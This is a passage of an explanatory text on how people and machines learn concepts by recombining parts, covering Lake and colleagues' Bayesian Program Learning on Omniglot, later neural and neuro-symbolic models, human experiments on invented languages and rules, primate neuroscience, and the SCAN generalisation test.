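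Suppose BPL now has to judge whether a second picture, I2, shows the same character as the first, I1. It takes each parse of I1, leaves the program as it is, and changes only the details of the writing until the result looks as much like I2 as possible. The score is the logarithm of

P(I2 | I1) ≈ Σ w_k × max [ P(I2 | θ) × P(θ | ψ_k) ]

where w_k is the weight of parse k and the maximum is over the ways of writing, θ. (To allow for some uncertainty about the program itself, BPL also averages P(θ | ψ_k) over ten slight variants of it.) With enough stretching, a program for one letter might be made to resemble another, but P(θ | ψ_k) would then be tiny.

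In an example with invented numbers, BPL has two parses of a character, with weights 0.8 and 0.2. Given a new picture of the same character, the bracketed term is 0.02 for the first parse and 0.10 for the second, so the total is 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.036. Given a picture of a different character, the values are 0.001 and 0.004, and the total is 0.0016. The matching picture scores 22.5 times as high. More than half of its score comes from the parse with the lower weight, which is a good reason to keep more than one parse.

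The real probabilities are much smaller because the model must account for 11,025 pixels. In one example from Lake and colleagues, the log score is −646 for the matching picture and −1,276 and −1,794 for two others. The weights are also much more unequal. The best parse in that example has a log probability of −505 and the next best −593, so the best has about 10³⁸ times the weight. The second parse could still decide the outcome if it fitted the new picture better by more than 88 on the log scale, which is small compared with the gaps of several hundred between the pictures' scores.

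BPL actually scores pictures in both directions. It parses the candidate and refits it to the test picture, then parses the test picture and refits it to the candidate, and combines the results as

log [ P(I2 | I1) × P(I1 | I2) / P(I1) ]

Here I1 is the candidate and I2 is the test picture. By Bayes' rule, P(I1 | I2) / P(I1) equals P(I2 | I1) / P(I2), and P(I2) is the same for every candidate, so a perfect search would choose the same character whether it scored the match in one direction or both. BPL's search is imperfect, and Lake and colleagues found in pilot tests that the two-way rule did better.

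BPL can also draw new examples of a character by picking one of its parses and writing it again with fresh noise. The best parse usually has nearly all the weight, so BPL would have repeated the same interpretation almost every time. Lake and colleagues blamed this more on the model's probabilities than on the search. They replaced the weights with ones based on rank, so this part of BPL is not strictly Bayesian. They kept ten parses and weighted them 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which means BPL uses the best parse about a third of the time.

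### Omniglot and the five tasks

To test the model, Lake and colleagues collected a data set called Omniglot, which contains 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets. The alphabets include Hebrew, Korean and Greek, as well as scripts invented for television, such as the one in *Futurama*. Online workers copied the characters with a mouse or trackpad, producing twenty drawings of each, and the software recorded the movements that produced each drawing as well as the finished picture. Models learn from a background set of thirty alphabets, which contain 964 characters. The tests use the other twenty alphabets and provide only pictures.

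The tasks are to recognise a new character from one example, divide it into strokes, draw new examples of it, invent a new character for an unfamiliar alphabet, and invent one with no alphabet to follow.

On the recognition task, a person or model sees one character and has to find the same character among twenty from the same alphabet, in someone else's handwriting. Guessing would be wrong 95 per cent of the time. Forty people answered ten questions each and had an error rate of 4.5 per cent, while BPL had an error rate of 3.3 per cent over 400 questions. People made 18 mistakes and BPL made about 13, which is too small a difference to rank them, especially as the people answered quickly and had no reward for accuracy.

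The neural networks did worse. Lake and colleagues trained a convolutional network, the standard kind for images, to tell the 964 background characters apart, then used it to match new characters by how similarly its units responded to them. Its error rate was 13.5 per cent. A Siamese network, which learns to judge whether two pictures show the same character, had an error rate of 8.0 per cent after training on many distorted copies of the background characters. Comparing the positions of the inked pixels gave 38.8 per cent.

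Lake and colleagues ran the drawing tasks as "visual Turing tests", in which judges saw work by people next to work by the model and had to pick out the model's. Judges who can't tell the difference are right 50 per cent of the time, which is the best result a model can get. In the test of new examples, each judge compared pairs of grids, one with nine drawings of a character by people and the other with nine by BPL. All the drawings used the same simulated ink, so judges couldn't tell them apart by the look of the line.

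| Task | BPL | Without learning to learn | Without compositionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising a new character (errors) | 3.3% | 11.0% | 14.0% |
| Drawing new examples (judges right) | 52% | 80% | 65% |
| Dividing into strokes, shown as films (judges right) | 59% | 71% | not tested |
| Inventing a character for an alphabet (judges right) | 49% | 69% | not tested |
| Inventing a character freely (judges right) | 51% | 64% | 68% |

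The version without compositionality must draw the whole character as one continuous curve. "Without learning to learn" refers to different changes in different rows. For the top two rows, Lake and colleagues tripled BPL's setting for how much examples of one character vary. For the row on films, they randomised the order and direction of the strokes. For the last two, they removed what BPL had learned about the usual shapes, positions and relations of strokes.

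This last change made almost no difference to recognition. With no preference for familiar primitives, and with every stroke starting at a place of its own, BPL was wrong 3.5 per cent of the time. Judges of its new examples were right 54 per cent of the time instead of 52. So the library of reusable parts, the feature that sounds most like a stock of old concepts, was important when BPL had to invent characters but contributed little to learning a character from one example. Dividing the character into parts of some kind and knowing how much they vary did help with that.

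BPL did worst on the films. Each showed a person or BPL drawing the same character, with the ink changing colour whenever the pen lifted. Judges correctly identified BPL 59 per cent of the time. The films are the most direct test of whether BPL recovers the way people draw, and BPL does so only approximately. When the films showed BPL's strokes in random order, judges were right 71 per cent of the time, so BPL had learned something about stroke order.

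The 49 per cent for inventing characters is close to chance, but it is an average over judges who disagreed. Of the 35 judges, eight reliably did better than chance and ten reliably did worse. Those ten could also tell the two sets apart but mislabelled them, so about half of the judges could see a difference. In another condition, Lake and colleagues showed BPL's characters beside the wrong alphabets, and judges were again right 49 per cent of the time. The test therefore gives little evidence about whether BPL can match an alphabet's style, although Lake and colleagues report a separate experiment in which BPL was about as sensitive to style as people were.

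Lake and colleagues also gave people only three seconds to draw an invented character, because with more time they might have drawn something complex that gave them away as human. BPL chooses the shape of each stroke without regard to the others, so its invented strokes could overlap in unnatural ways. To match real characters better, Lake and colleagues produced 200 characters from 4,000 samples. They also added a rule that favours reusing whole strokes. After J strokes, a stroke already used m times is reused with probability m / (J + α), and a new one appears with probability α / (J + α). If α is 1 and there have been nine strokes, a stroke used three times has a probability of 3/10, and a new one has 1/10. Without this rule, judges of the freely invented characters were right 57 per cent of the time.

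### Was the answer supplied in advance?

BPL's designers supplied the ideas of pens, strokes and pauses, the four relations between strokes, and a procedure for turning pen movements into ink. BPL also learned from recordings of people drawing, while the networks learned only from pictures. A sceptic could say that BPL learns characters quickly because most of the learning had already happened before it saw them.

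Lake and colleagues admit that the causal structure is "prewired". They suggest that a model could construct it by learning to learn at a deeper level, but they didn't build one. They also argue, as Lake and Tenenbaum did about Frostbite, that people don't start from nothing either. In *The Omniglot challenge*, Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019) say that researchers should give models whatever inductive biases people bring to handwriting, but only a small amount of practice. They argue that thirty alphabets is more than most people know, and recommend five.

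BPL's built-in structure replaces a lot of data, so it still does well with less training. Lake and colleagues retrained it in 2015 on two different sets of five alphabets, and its error rates were 4.3 and 4.0 per cent, compared with 24.0 and 22.3 per cent for the convolutional network. Judges correctly distinguished its new examples from human drawings 52 per cent of the time for one set and 57 per cent for the other, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

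This is a fair answer if BPL is a theory of how literate adults learn characters. It is weaker as a comparison with networks, because BPL and the convolutional network differ in both structure and what they learned from, so we can't tell which difference caused the gap between them. The weakened versions of BPL are better evidence, since they learned from the same drawings as the full model. The answer also doesn't cover children. Davis and Marcus pointed out that children recognise letters before they can write them properly, and Lake and colleagues proposed giving the recognition task to infants too young to scribble.

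Building in so much also limits what BPL can learn. Parab notes that a language designed for one class of concepts is more efficient to search but less general, whereas people learn concepts of many kinds. BPL cannot represent a cat, for example. Lake and colleagues thought the approach would carry over to other things people produce from parts, such as spoken words, where phonemes form syllables and syllables form words. An early model like this, without the causal part, captured some of how English speakers learn Japanese words. Even within handwriting, BPL does not represent whether lines are parallel or a character is symmetric, or that the bar across a 7 is optional.

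### Easier tests

Omniglot became a popular test for neural networks, and within three years several had error rates at or below the human rate of 4.5 per cent. Many of them used meta-learning, training on many small learning tasks so that the system gets better at learning new ones. Each task, or episode, might consist of one picture of each of twenty characters and more pictures to match to them. A prototypical network, for example, learns to turn pictures into vectors so that a new picture's vector is closest to that of the example of the same character.

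But most of these networks were solving an easier version of the problem, which Oriol Vinyals and colleagues introduced in 2016. In their version, the characters to choose from come from different alphabets, which makes the task easier because characters in the same alphabet tend to look alike. It also has more background characters to learn from, 4,800 instead of 964, partly because it counts each character's rotations by 90, 180 and 270 degrees as new characters.

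On this easier version, a prototypical network had an error rate of 4.0 per cent, which looks similar to human performance. When Lake and colleagues retrained one for the original task, its error rate was 13.7 per cent, no better than that of the simple convolutional network of 2015. They relied largely on the default settings of the published code, so the network's designers might have done better, but other networks show a similar drop in accuracy.

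| Model | Original task, 30 alphabets | Original task, 5 alphabets | Same alphabet, extra characters | Different alphabets, extra characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.5% | | | |
| BPL | 3.3% | 4.2% | | |
| Convolutional network | 13.5% | 23.2% | | |
| Prototypical network | 13.7% | 30.1% | 6.0% | 4.0% |
| Variational homoencoder | 18.7% | | | 4.8% |
| Recursive cortical network | 7.3% | | | |
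| Attentive recurrent comparator | | | 1.5% | 2.5% |

The attentive recurrent comparator, which looks back and forth between two pictures, made fewer errors than BPL, even with characters from the same alphabet. But it learned from four times as many characters as BPL did, plus distorted copies, and it can only recognize characters. The variational homoencoder and the recursive cortical network can also generate them. Lake and colleagues doubted that judges would mistake such networks' drawings for people's, because the drawings often varied too much or too little and had poorly formed strokes. Nobody had run that experiment. Their main complaint was that no new model had attempted all five tasks.

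### Putting networks inside the program

In *Learning Task-General Representations with Generative Neuro-Symbolic Modeling*, Feinman and Lake (2020) tried to combine the two approaches. They kept BPL's overall design, in which a program generates a type of character, writes it and renders it in ink, but replaced BPL's simple probability tables and curves with neural networks.

Their model works on an image of the unfinished character. One network takes in the image and gives probabilities for where the next stroke should start. Another produces the stroke bit by bit, and ordinary code draws it onto the image. A third network then gives the probability that the character is finished. Each stroke can therefore depend on everything drawn so far, which BPL doesn't allow. The networks also learned from the drawings where strokes tend to join, without being given the four relations.

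The model's error rate on the original recognition task was 5.7 per cent, lower than that of every network in the table that had the same background characters but higher than BPL's 3.3 per cent. One reason Feinman and Lake give for the gap with BPL is that their model can adjust the shape and position of strokes to fit a new picture but can't change how many there are, so it fails when someone writes the same character with a different number of strokes. This seems more likely than their other suggestion, that BPL's rigid relations between strokes are the key to its advantage, because BPL did almost as well in 2015 with no relations at all.

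The model improved on BPL's weaknesses. Its invented characters look more complex and more like real ones than BPL's raw samples, without any selection afterwards. In the examples Feinman and Lake print, it also divides characters into strokes more as people do. For one character that everybody drew the same way, it gave the same parse for all nine pictures, while BPL gave odd parses for two. For another character, which people drew in several ways, it gave several parses, while BPL gave only one.

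However, Feinman and Lake compared these drawings by eye, and some of the new examples have strokes that don't quite meet. They report that their model assigns unseen characters a higher probability per pixel than two purely neural models do. But the three models used pictures of different sizes, and neighbouring pixels are easier to predict in a larger picture. They left visual Turing tests and the task of inventing a character for a given alphabet to future work.

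### Since 2020

Their model, like BPL, needed recordings of people drawing. *Drawing out of Distribution with Neuro-Symbolic Generative Models* (Liang, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2022) introduced a system that learns to draw with strokes from pictures alone. A network proposes the strokes quickly, without BPL's long search. This weakens the objection about drawing data, but the designers still built in the idea of a stroke, and they tested the system on only some of the five tasks.

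Zou and Kurtz (2024), in *Abstracted Gaussian Prototypes for 'True' One-Shot Concept Learning*, went further and gave their system no background alphabets. It treats the inked pixels of one picture as points and fits ten overlapping oval clouds to them. The clouds serve as rough parts, and sampling more points from them gives a fuller version of the character. To compare two characters, the system counts the points that match and subtracts 1.4 times the number that don't. To draw characters, it makes hundreds of variants of the examples, trains a small network on them, and thins the network's output into lines.

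Zou and Kurtz's system picked the right character out of twenty from the same alphabet 71.0 per cent of the time. This is far worse than BPL, but about as good as the prototypical network after training on five alphabets. Twenty online judges tried to tell the system's drawings from people's. They were right 57.5 per cent of the time for new examples, 52 per cent for characters invented for an alphabet, and 47.5 per cent for free invention. Zou and Kurtz conclude that a system can do well without causal knowledge of how people draw, and without learning to learn.

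The drawing results suggest that a judge looking at finished characters may not be able to tell whether the artist knew anything about pens. There were only ten comparisons per task, however, so a small difference would have been hard to detect. Zou and Kurtz's system also has more help than "from scratch" suggests. They chose the number of clouds and the figure of 1.4 by testing on other characters. The system tries each picture shifted and slightly rotated before comparing it, which gives it a crude version of the knowledge about how examples vary that mattered so much for BPL's recognition. Thinning the output into lines builds in the fact that characters consist of lines. Zou and Kurtz skipped the task of dividing a character into strokes, which they consider less central, but knowing how people draw should matter most on that task.

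Researchers have also continued to use easier versions of the data. *Latent Representation Matters* (2024) compares people and machines at drawing from one example, but its models train on all except three characters of every alphabet, so the test characters come from alphabets the models have already seen.

More recent systems perform related tasks. *PenGPT* (2026) presents a transformer that imitates a person's handwriting after reading one to three words of it. The model learns a new style for letters it already knows, and its samples include a few misspellings, such as "Wretten". The system in *Enabling Stroke-Level Structural Analysis of Hieroglyphic Scripts without Language-Specific Priors* (2026) divides Chinese, Japanese and ancient oracle-bone characters into strokes.

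Researchers have used Omniglot mainly to test the vision of general-purpose models. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (Qiu, Meurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two models from 2025, could tell if one picture was a rotated copy of another. On Omniglot's characters the models were right 75.6 and 76.9 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. On photographs they scored 99.5 and 92.7 per cent. Qiu and colleagues think the models rely more on recognising familiar things than on comparing shapes. Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because both models did worse on handwritten English letters (about 68 per cent) than on Omniglot. Recognising a rotated copy of a picture is also a different task from learning a character and writing it in another hand.

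BPL still seems to be the only model that anyone has tested on all five tasks.

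## Do people really learn by recombining parts?

BPL can draw a new character well enough to fool a judge, but a system can match people on a task without working the way they do. Handwriting also makes the difference hard to detect, because literate adults have years of practice with letters. Lake and Baroni avoided this problem by inventing a small language.

### An invented language

In an online experiment, 25 adults studied 14 instructions, each a string of made-up words next to a row of coloured circles. They then had to produce the circles for 10 new instructions. Nobody told them what the words meant. The words and colours varied from person to person, and this table shows one version.

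| Word | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| dax, wif, lug | one colour each | "dax" is RED, "wif" is GREEN, "lug" is BLUE |
| fep | repeat the colour before it three times | "dax fep" is RED RED RED |
| blicket | put the colour after it between two of the colour before it | "wif blicket dax" is GREEN RED GREEN |
| kiki | swap the order of what stands on either side | "dax kiki lug" is BLUE RED |

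A fourth colour word, "zup", appeared in the examples only by itself. People saw two examples of each operation (fep, blicket and kiki) and then longer instructions that combined them.

One such combination is "wif blicket dax kiki lug". The longer examples show that kiki applies last, to everything on either side of it. The left side, "wif blicket dax", gives GREEN RED GREEN, and the right side, "lug", gives BLUE. Kiki puts the right side first, so the answer is BLUE GREEN RED GREEN.

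People got the whole row of circles right 80.7 per cent of the time. Someone who knew the row's length but guessed at random would get a row of two circles right 2.8 per cent of the time, and longer rows much less often. When the answer was longer than any row in the examples, people were still right 72.5 per cent of the time, so they showed some productivity as well as systematicity.

These scores come from attentive people who had already learned the parts. Lake and Baroni excluded five of their 30 recruits for failing simple checks, and dropped 13 per cent of the remaining data because participants couldn't reproduce the study examples. The examples stayed on the screen, so nobody had to remember them. These choices are reasonable for a test of systematicity, but the scores don't measure how many people would master the parts.

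The mistakes showed patterns. In 24.4 per cent of them, people gave one circle for each word, as if "fep" were another colour. In 23.3 per cent of the errors on instructions with "kiki", people kept the circles in the order of the words, for example answering RED BLUE for "dax kiki lug".

To see whether people already have these habits, Lake and Baroni gave 29 other adults seven instructions, such as "fep fep" and "fep wif", with no examples, and asked for plausible guesses. Eighteen people used one circle per word, 23 kept the circles in the order of the words, and 27 gave a different answer to every instruction, which is a form of mutual exclusivity. Seventeen of the 29 (58.6 per cent) gave answers that fitted all three biases. These biases would help people with "dax" and "wif" but hinder them with "kiki".

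Lake and Baroni then asked which models predicted people's answers, including the wrong ones. They scored each model by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the answers, so a score closer to zero is better.

| Model | Task with examples | Task without examples |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | −1,926.5 | −1,547.0 |
| Correct rules plus random slips | −538.8 | not tested |
| Correct rules plus people's biases | −357.2 | −1,008.5 |
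| Neural network trained for both tasks | −349.2 | −635.7 |

The network, which was trained on many other invented languages, predicted people's answers best on both tasks. On the task with examples, it did only slightly better than the model with rules and biases, but that model was given the correct rules, while the network had to infer them from the 14 examples. On the task without examples, the network did far better, but it had also been trained on answers from most of the participants before predicting the rest, and the model with rules could not learn any habit beyond the three biases.

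### Crystals and alien figures

Unlike a sentence, which is already divided into words, a picture has no parts marked out for the learner. In *People infer recursive visual concepts from just a few examples*, Lake and Piantadosi (2019) tested whether people could find a hidden rule in a picture. They showed people "alien crystals" and asked how the crystals would look after growing further.

Each crystal grows by a rule that rewrites a string of drawing commands. For example, a rule might replace the symbol F with G−G+F+G−G, where F and G both draw a straight line, minus turns left and plus turns right. With right-angled turns, this draws a square bump whose top is the new F. Applying the rule again puts another bump on top of the first. A rule that applies to its own output is recursive.

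Thirty people saw 24 crystals and, for each one, chose the next stage of growth from six pictures. They were right 64.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.7 per cent for guessing. People who had seen every stage of growth did no better than people who had seen only the starting line and the latest stage. However, Lake and Piantadosi point out that people could have used a shortcut, choosing the picture that contains a smaller copy of the crystal on show.

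The shortcut doesn't help people produce the next stage, so another experiment asked them to do that by clicking on the lines that should sprout. Each crystal had between 22 and 125 lines, and an answer counted as correct only if every line was right. People who had seen every stage succeeded 59.9 per cent of the time. Those who had seen only the latest stage succeeded 24.4 per cent of the time, about the same as the 23.1 per cent they would have scored by making every line sprout on every crystal. They still got 70 per cent of the individual lines right, compared with 57.7 per cent for making no lines sprout, so they had learned something. But learning a recursive rule from one picture seems to be close to the limit of what people can do.

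Lake and Piantadosi's version of BPL, which searches for growth rules, predicted people's responses best. With unlimited search it made no mistakes, so they limited the search until it was right about as often as people were. On the multiple-choice task, it then tended to fail on the same crystals as people (a correlation of 0.58, where 1 is a perfect match). On the drawing task, its failures didn't match people's in this way, and the number of clicks a crystal needed was a better guide to its difficulty. Without recursion, the model fell to 30.4 per cent on the multiple-choice task. A convolutional network scored 4.4 per cent, because it chose whatever looked most like the last picture. No other model in the comparison could learn a growth rule, and the designers had given BPL the same language they used to write the crystals. The result is therefore good evidence that people look for some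 rule of this kind, but weak evidence about the form it takes in their heads.

Parts can also make up a concept in several ways. A bicycle has certain parts in a fixed arrangement, while a vehicle can have many arrangements. A sun shield has to be upright. A pair is any two of the same thing. In *Compositional diversity in visual concept learning*, Zhou, Feinman and Lake (2024) built "alien figures" from simple shapes according to rules like these. They showed people one to six examples and asked which new figures belonged with them.

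Their Bayesian model, like BPL, represents a concept as a program, and its prior gives shorter programs higher probability. If a program can produce n figures, each example has probability 1/n, so the likelihood is highest for the narrowest concept that fits the examples.

Suppose someone sees the same figure three times, always the same way up. The examples have probability 1 if the concept allows only that orientation, and (1/4)³, or 1/64, if it allows all four equally. The evidence favours the narrow concept by 64 to 1, yet people tended to accept the figure when it was turned. To fit their answers, the model needed a prior probability of 0.999 that orientation doesn't matter. Leaving aside its other settings, the odds that orientation doesn't matter would start at 999 to 1 and still be about 16 to 1 after the three examples. Zhou, Feinman and Lake suggest that people are used to objects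 keeping their names when turned over.

This model predicted people's judgements best, with an average correlation of 0.901. The correlation fell to 0.835 without variables, which the model needs to represent a pair of anything, and to 0.810 without the idea of a part that defines a concept. A model that compared each new figure with the stored examples, using features from a neural network trained on photographs, reached only 0.577.

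The researchers also asked 130 people to build a new figure of each kind. Forty-two of them, nearly a third, copied an example every time instead of recombining parts, although some of them had instructions to make something new. The analysis covers only the other 88.

The others did more than the Bayesian model predicted. If the examples showed a figure in three of its four orientations, people usually chose the fourth. They completed a pattern in this way on 59 per cent of the trials that allowed it. The Bayesian model treats examples as independent draws, so it gives the missing orientation no more probability than the other three. A hybrid in the style of Feinman and Lake's handwriting model, in which neural networks choose each part and how to attach it, predicted the figures best and gave them about a third more probability than the Bayesian model did. Its training included made-up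 cases of pattern completion, but it beat the Bayesian model even when trained without them.

### When the order of steps matters

Combining two operations is harder when one changes what the other can work on. Chopping potatoes makes them ready to fry, but puréeing them makes frying impossible. In *Compositional learning of functions in humans and machines* (2024), Zhou, Lake and Williams used a game about a car factory to test whether people keep track of such effects.

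Each factory unit changes one part of a car, but only if the car is suitable. One unit might add a window to a car without one, and another might paint any window green. If a windowless car goes through the units in that order, it comes out with a green window. In the opposite order, the window stays plain because it is added after the painting.

The 117 players saw nine cars go through each unit and then predicted what would happen to new cars. They were right 95.4 per cent of the time for one unit and 86.8 per cent for two in a row, though they had never seen two together. Accuracy was between 85.8 and 88.8 per cent for all four kinds of interaction and didn't differ reliably, although linguists have proposed that some kinds are easier to learn than others. People most often went wrong by applying only one of the units or applying them in the wrong order. As with the invented language,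 these were careful participants, because Zhou, Lake and Williams invited only the volunteers, out of 196, who scored over 90 per cent on a quiz about the game.

The model that predicted people best was a transformer first trained on 50,000 small tasks of this kind, then on some of the players' answers and on artificial mistakes. It gave the cars that other players built a typical probability of about 20 per cent, compared with 6 per cent before the extra training. But the researchers compared it only with other versions of itself, so a model that searched for programs might have done just as well.

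### What limits recombination

Players in the car factory were told which units to use and in what order. Outside the laboratory, people often have to discover what the parts are, and they are less reliable at this.

Dekker, Otto and Summerfield (2022), in *Curriculum learning for human compositional generalization*, asked people to drag a pirate to the right place on a screen. A coloured shape indicated where to go. In one version, its colour might give the column and its shape the row, but nobody told participants this. Five colours and five shapes make 25 combinations. In each of 14 rounds, people got feedback on nine combinations, then placed the pirate for the other 16 without feedback.

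Among people who learned the nine places, 72 per cent generalised, meaning that in the later rounds their answers to new combinations fitted the true rule better than random placing. The share of all participants would be lower, because Dekker and colleagues had excluded 127 of the 605, mostly for poor performance on the training items.

Whether people generalised depended on which examples they saw and in what order. When the nine examples formed one row and one column, 47 of 58 people generalised if they saw the whole row before the column or the reverse, compared with 36 of 60 who saw the same kind of examples in random order. The choice of examples mattered even more. In a separate experiment, about three quarters of people generalised from a row and a column, but only 21 of 61 did so from the two diagonals. Colour and shape change together along a diagonal, so it is hard to tell which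 of them controls what. The effects were in the same direction but smaller when colour and shape gave an angle and a distance from the centre.

Only 11 per cent of ordinary neural networks generalised at all. Dekker and colleagues got closer to people with a network whose connections open only when an input and an output change together from one trial to the next. It reproduced most of the effects of order and choice, but did much worse than people when it learned angles and distances from badly chosen examples. A later paper, *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning*, instead attributes both the recombination and the advantage of an orderly sequence to in-context learning, in which a network learns from examples in its input without changing its weights. Neither account requires an explicit program.

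The order of examples also affects which rule people learn. In *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition*, people worked out how one object changes another. Those who saw examples that isolated one piece of the rule before they saw the rest later made predictions that matched the full rule 44.7 per cent of the time, compared with 22.6 per cent for people who saw the examples in a less helpful order. Other rules also fitted the examples, so a mismatch isn't strictly an error.

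One explanation is that people have limited memory and little time to search. Another research group, Zhou, Nagy and colleagues (2026), in *Path-dependent program induction under resource constraints explains human sequence learning*, put both limits into a model of how people remember tunes. Their model looks for the program that minimises

loss = number of wrong notes + β × length of the program

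where a larger β means a tighter memory. It considers only a few candidate programs, and it can store useful fragments for later.

Suppose the tune is D, E, F, B, and the loss is the number of errors plus β times the memory used. Storing the notes one by one takes four units of memory and gives no errors, so the loss is 4β. Storing "start at D and go up three steps" might take two units, but it gives G instead of B, so the loss is 1 + 2β. If β is more than a half, the learner has a lower loss if they remember the tune wrongly. Reusing fragments from earlier tunes takes less memory, so two people who hear the same tunes in different orders can end up remembering them differently.

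Ninety-six people learned five melodies in segments of about 15 notes. They recalled 46 per cent of the notes wrongly, compared with the 83 per cent expected from random choice. Among the errors that the researchers could classify, the most common was replacing part of a melody with something simpler, which happened about five times as often as wrongly repeating earlier notes. The researchers defined "simpler" using their own language of programs, so this finding partly depends on their model.

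Their model, which keeps one store of fragments for the current melody and another for all melodies, was the best fit for 53 of the 96 people. Models with one store or none were the best fit for 38, and models that only repeat notes or memorise chunks were the best fit for five. In tests on simulated data, when the two-store model fitted best, it had generated the data about three quarters of the time, so another model probably describes some of the 53 better. But few of the 96 seem to have remembered the melodies only as chunks or repeated notes.

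### Shared components in monkeys' brains

If people recombine parts, the brain might use the same pattern of activity for a part wherever it occurs. In *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025) looked for such patterns in two macaques that had learned three related tasks.

In the shape task, a monkey judged whether a blob looked more like a bunny or a letter T and answered by looking to the upper left or lower right. In one colour task, it judged whether the blob was more red or more green and looked to the upper right or lower left. In the other colour task, it made the same colour judgement but answered with the eye movements of the shape task. Both monkeys did well on all three tasks, with 77 to 92 per cent correct.

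The researchers recorded neurons in five brain regions, including 480 neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex, an area important for controlling behaviour. They trained a classifier to tell red trials from green ones by the neurons' activity in one colour task, then tested it on the other, where it did better than chance. The two tasks required different eye movements for the same colour, so the classifier can't have been detecting the movements. Another classifier could read eye movements in both the shape task and the colour task that used the same movements. In that colour task, the colour signal came before the movement signal and predicted it trial by trial.

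The shared colour pattern was clearest in the prefrontal cortex. The monkeys had no cue telling them which task they were doing. As they worked it out, the shared colour signal grew stronger and the shape signal faded. In Neuroscience News' *Brain Rebuilds New Skills Using “Cognitive LEGO Blocks”*, senior author Timothy Buschman compares each component to a function in a computer program.

The data don't fully support the comparison. The monkeys had practised for months, and Tafazoli and colleagues leave open whether the shared patterns would help an animal learn a new task. A classifier can also read information from neurons even if the brain doesn't use that information, and the researchers did not disrupt the shared pattern to test whether performance on both tasks would suffer.

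Other animal experiments have had mixed results. The macaques in *Neural representation of action symbols in primate frontal cortex* drew pictures, including unfamiliar ones, by recombining strokes they had learned, which is close to what BPL does. Reboul, Claidière and colleagues (2025), in *Testing semantic compositionality in baboons (Papio papio) through relearning and generalization*, trained baboons to match pictures by shape or colour, depending on a symbol. In three experiments, the baboons showed no sign of applying the rules beyond the combinations they had memorised. The researchers acknowledge that more training might have helped.

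Researchers can rarely record single neurons in people, but they can in animals, and those recordings can show that a primate brain is able to reuse components. They can't show that human concepts work this way, because no monkey has learned a word from one example and used it in a new sentence. In *Cognitive Control* (2024), Badre describes experiments in which people correctly followed instructions for a new combination of familiar rules on the first try. In brain scans, a component produced similar patterns in the lateral prefrontal cortex in old and new combinations. He also describes a rival view, that the brain builds a separate representation for each task, which would reduce interference between tasks but make the brain less flexible.

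### Are there programs in the mind?

The experiments make it hard to believe that people only store examples and compare new cases with them. In the crystal task, even the simplest drawing had over four million possible answers, yet people who had seen the crystal grow usually produced the right one.

People also do more than pick up statistical regularities. In *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning* (Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023), people uncovered red tiles on a grid while avoiding blue ones. Some boards followed a simple rule, such as symmetry. Others closely matched those boards in how neighbouring tiles went together but didn't follow the rule. People did better on the boards with rules, while neural networks trained on the game did slightly better on the others. The results suggest that people were using rules, but they don't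 show how people came to prefer them, since the participants had presumably met symmetry and rectangles long before the experiment.

Using a rule is different from having a program for it. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) distinguishes systematic behaviour from systematic representations, and notes that Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim was about representations. A mind with a program for kiki would answer "dax kiki lug" correctly, but so might a mind that had learned to answer correctly in some other way. In the invented language, a model with the rules written into it and a network without them predicted people's answers about equally well.

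Response times provide a little more evidence. When people recalled melodies, they paused where Zhou, Nagy and colleagues' model started a new piece of program, and the model's boundaries predicted these pauses better than any rival model's did. This suggests that people group notes roughly as the model does, but a neural network could also group notes. Even if people do use programs, a good fit doesn't show which language those programs are written in, as Lake and Piantadosi say of their own model.

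A more direct test would be to interfere with whatever someone has learned about "kiki" and see whether they make mistakes only on instructions that contain it. Researchers can't do this to a person, but they can do it to a neural network.

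## Can practice teach a neural network to recombine what it knows?

A network has to learn what "kiki" means before anyone can interfere with that knowledge, and ordinary training doesn't teach it. In 2023 Lake and Baroni trained a transformer in the usual way on the 14 study instructions from their experiment. In all ten runs, the network got all ten new instructions wrong, even though they gave it an unfair advantage by keeping the weights from whichever point in training suited the test best. They had found the same weakness six years earlier in a simpler language.

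### Learning to jump

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, a test in which a network has to translate commands into sequences of actions. Its 20,910 commands are built from 13 English words. "Jump left" means turn left, then jump. "Jump around right" means turn right and jump, four times. "Jump around right twice" repeats that sequence, for a total of 16 actions. "Walk", "run" and "look" can replace "jump" in any command.

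They tested 180 versions of recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time and were then the leading tool for machine translation. When the networks trained on a random 80 per cent of the commands, the best version got 99.8 per cent of the remaining, new commands right. Another version got about 93 per cent right after training on only 4 per cent of the commands.

Then Lake and Baroni left "jump" out of every command except the bare word "jump". The networks still saw all the combinations with other verbs, such as "run twice" and "walk around left". They also practised "jump" on its own, paired with its action, for about a tenth of their training. The best network got 1.2 per cent of the new "jump" commands right.

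The networks did much better with "turn left" than with "jump". After seeing "turn left" only on its own in training, the best network got 90.3 per cent of the longer commands right. This is probably because it had seen the left-turn action in many other sequences, such as the one for "walk left", whereas the jumping action appeared only in "jump". Even the successful networks made odd mistakes. One could follow "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left", much like Fodor and Pylyshyn's phrase-book speaker.

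An English speaker knows that jumping is the same sort of thing as walking, but to the network "jump" was an arbitrary symbol. Lake and Baroni accepted that this might make the test too opaque, so they added some longer "jump" commands to the training. With eight of them the network got 38.3 per cent of the remaining "jump" commands right, with 16 it got 77.8 per cent, and with 32 it got 88.4 per cent. A person who understood "twice" would not need that many examples to follow "jump twice".

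The networks also failed when answers were longer than those in training. After training on commands that needed up to 22 actions, the best network got 20.8 per cent right on commands that needed 24 to 48. When Lake and Baroni gave it the correct length of each answer, its score rose to 60.2 per cent, so stopping too early explained only some of the errors.

Transformers did not solve the problem by themselves. In the 2023 paper, an ordinary transformer made no errors on a random selection of SCAN commands but got 99.27 per cent of the "jump" commands wrong.

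### Hedgehogs as subjects and objects

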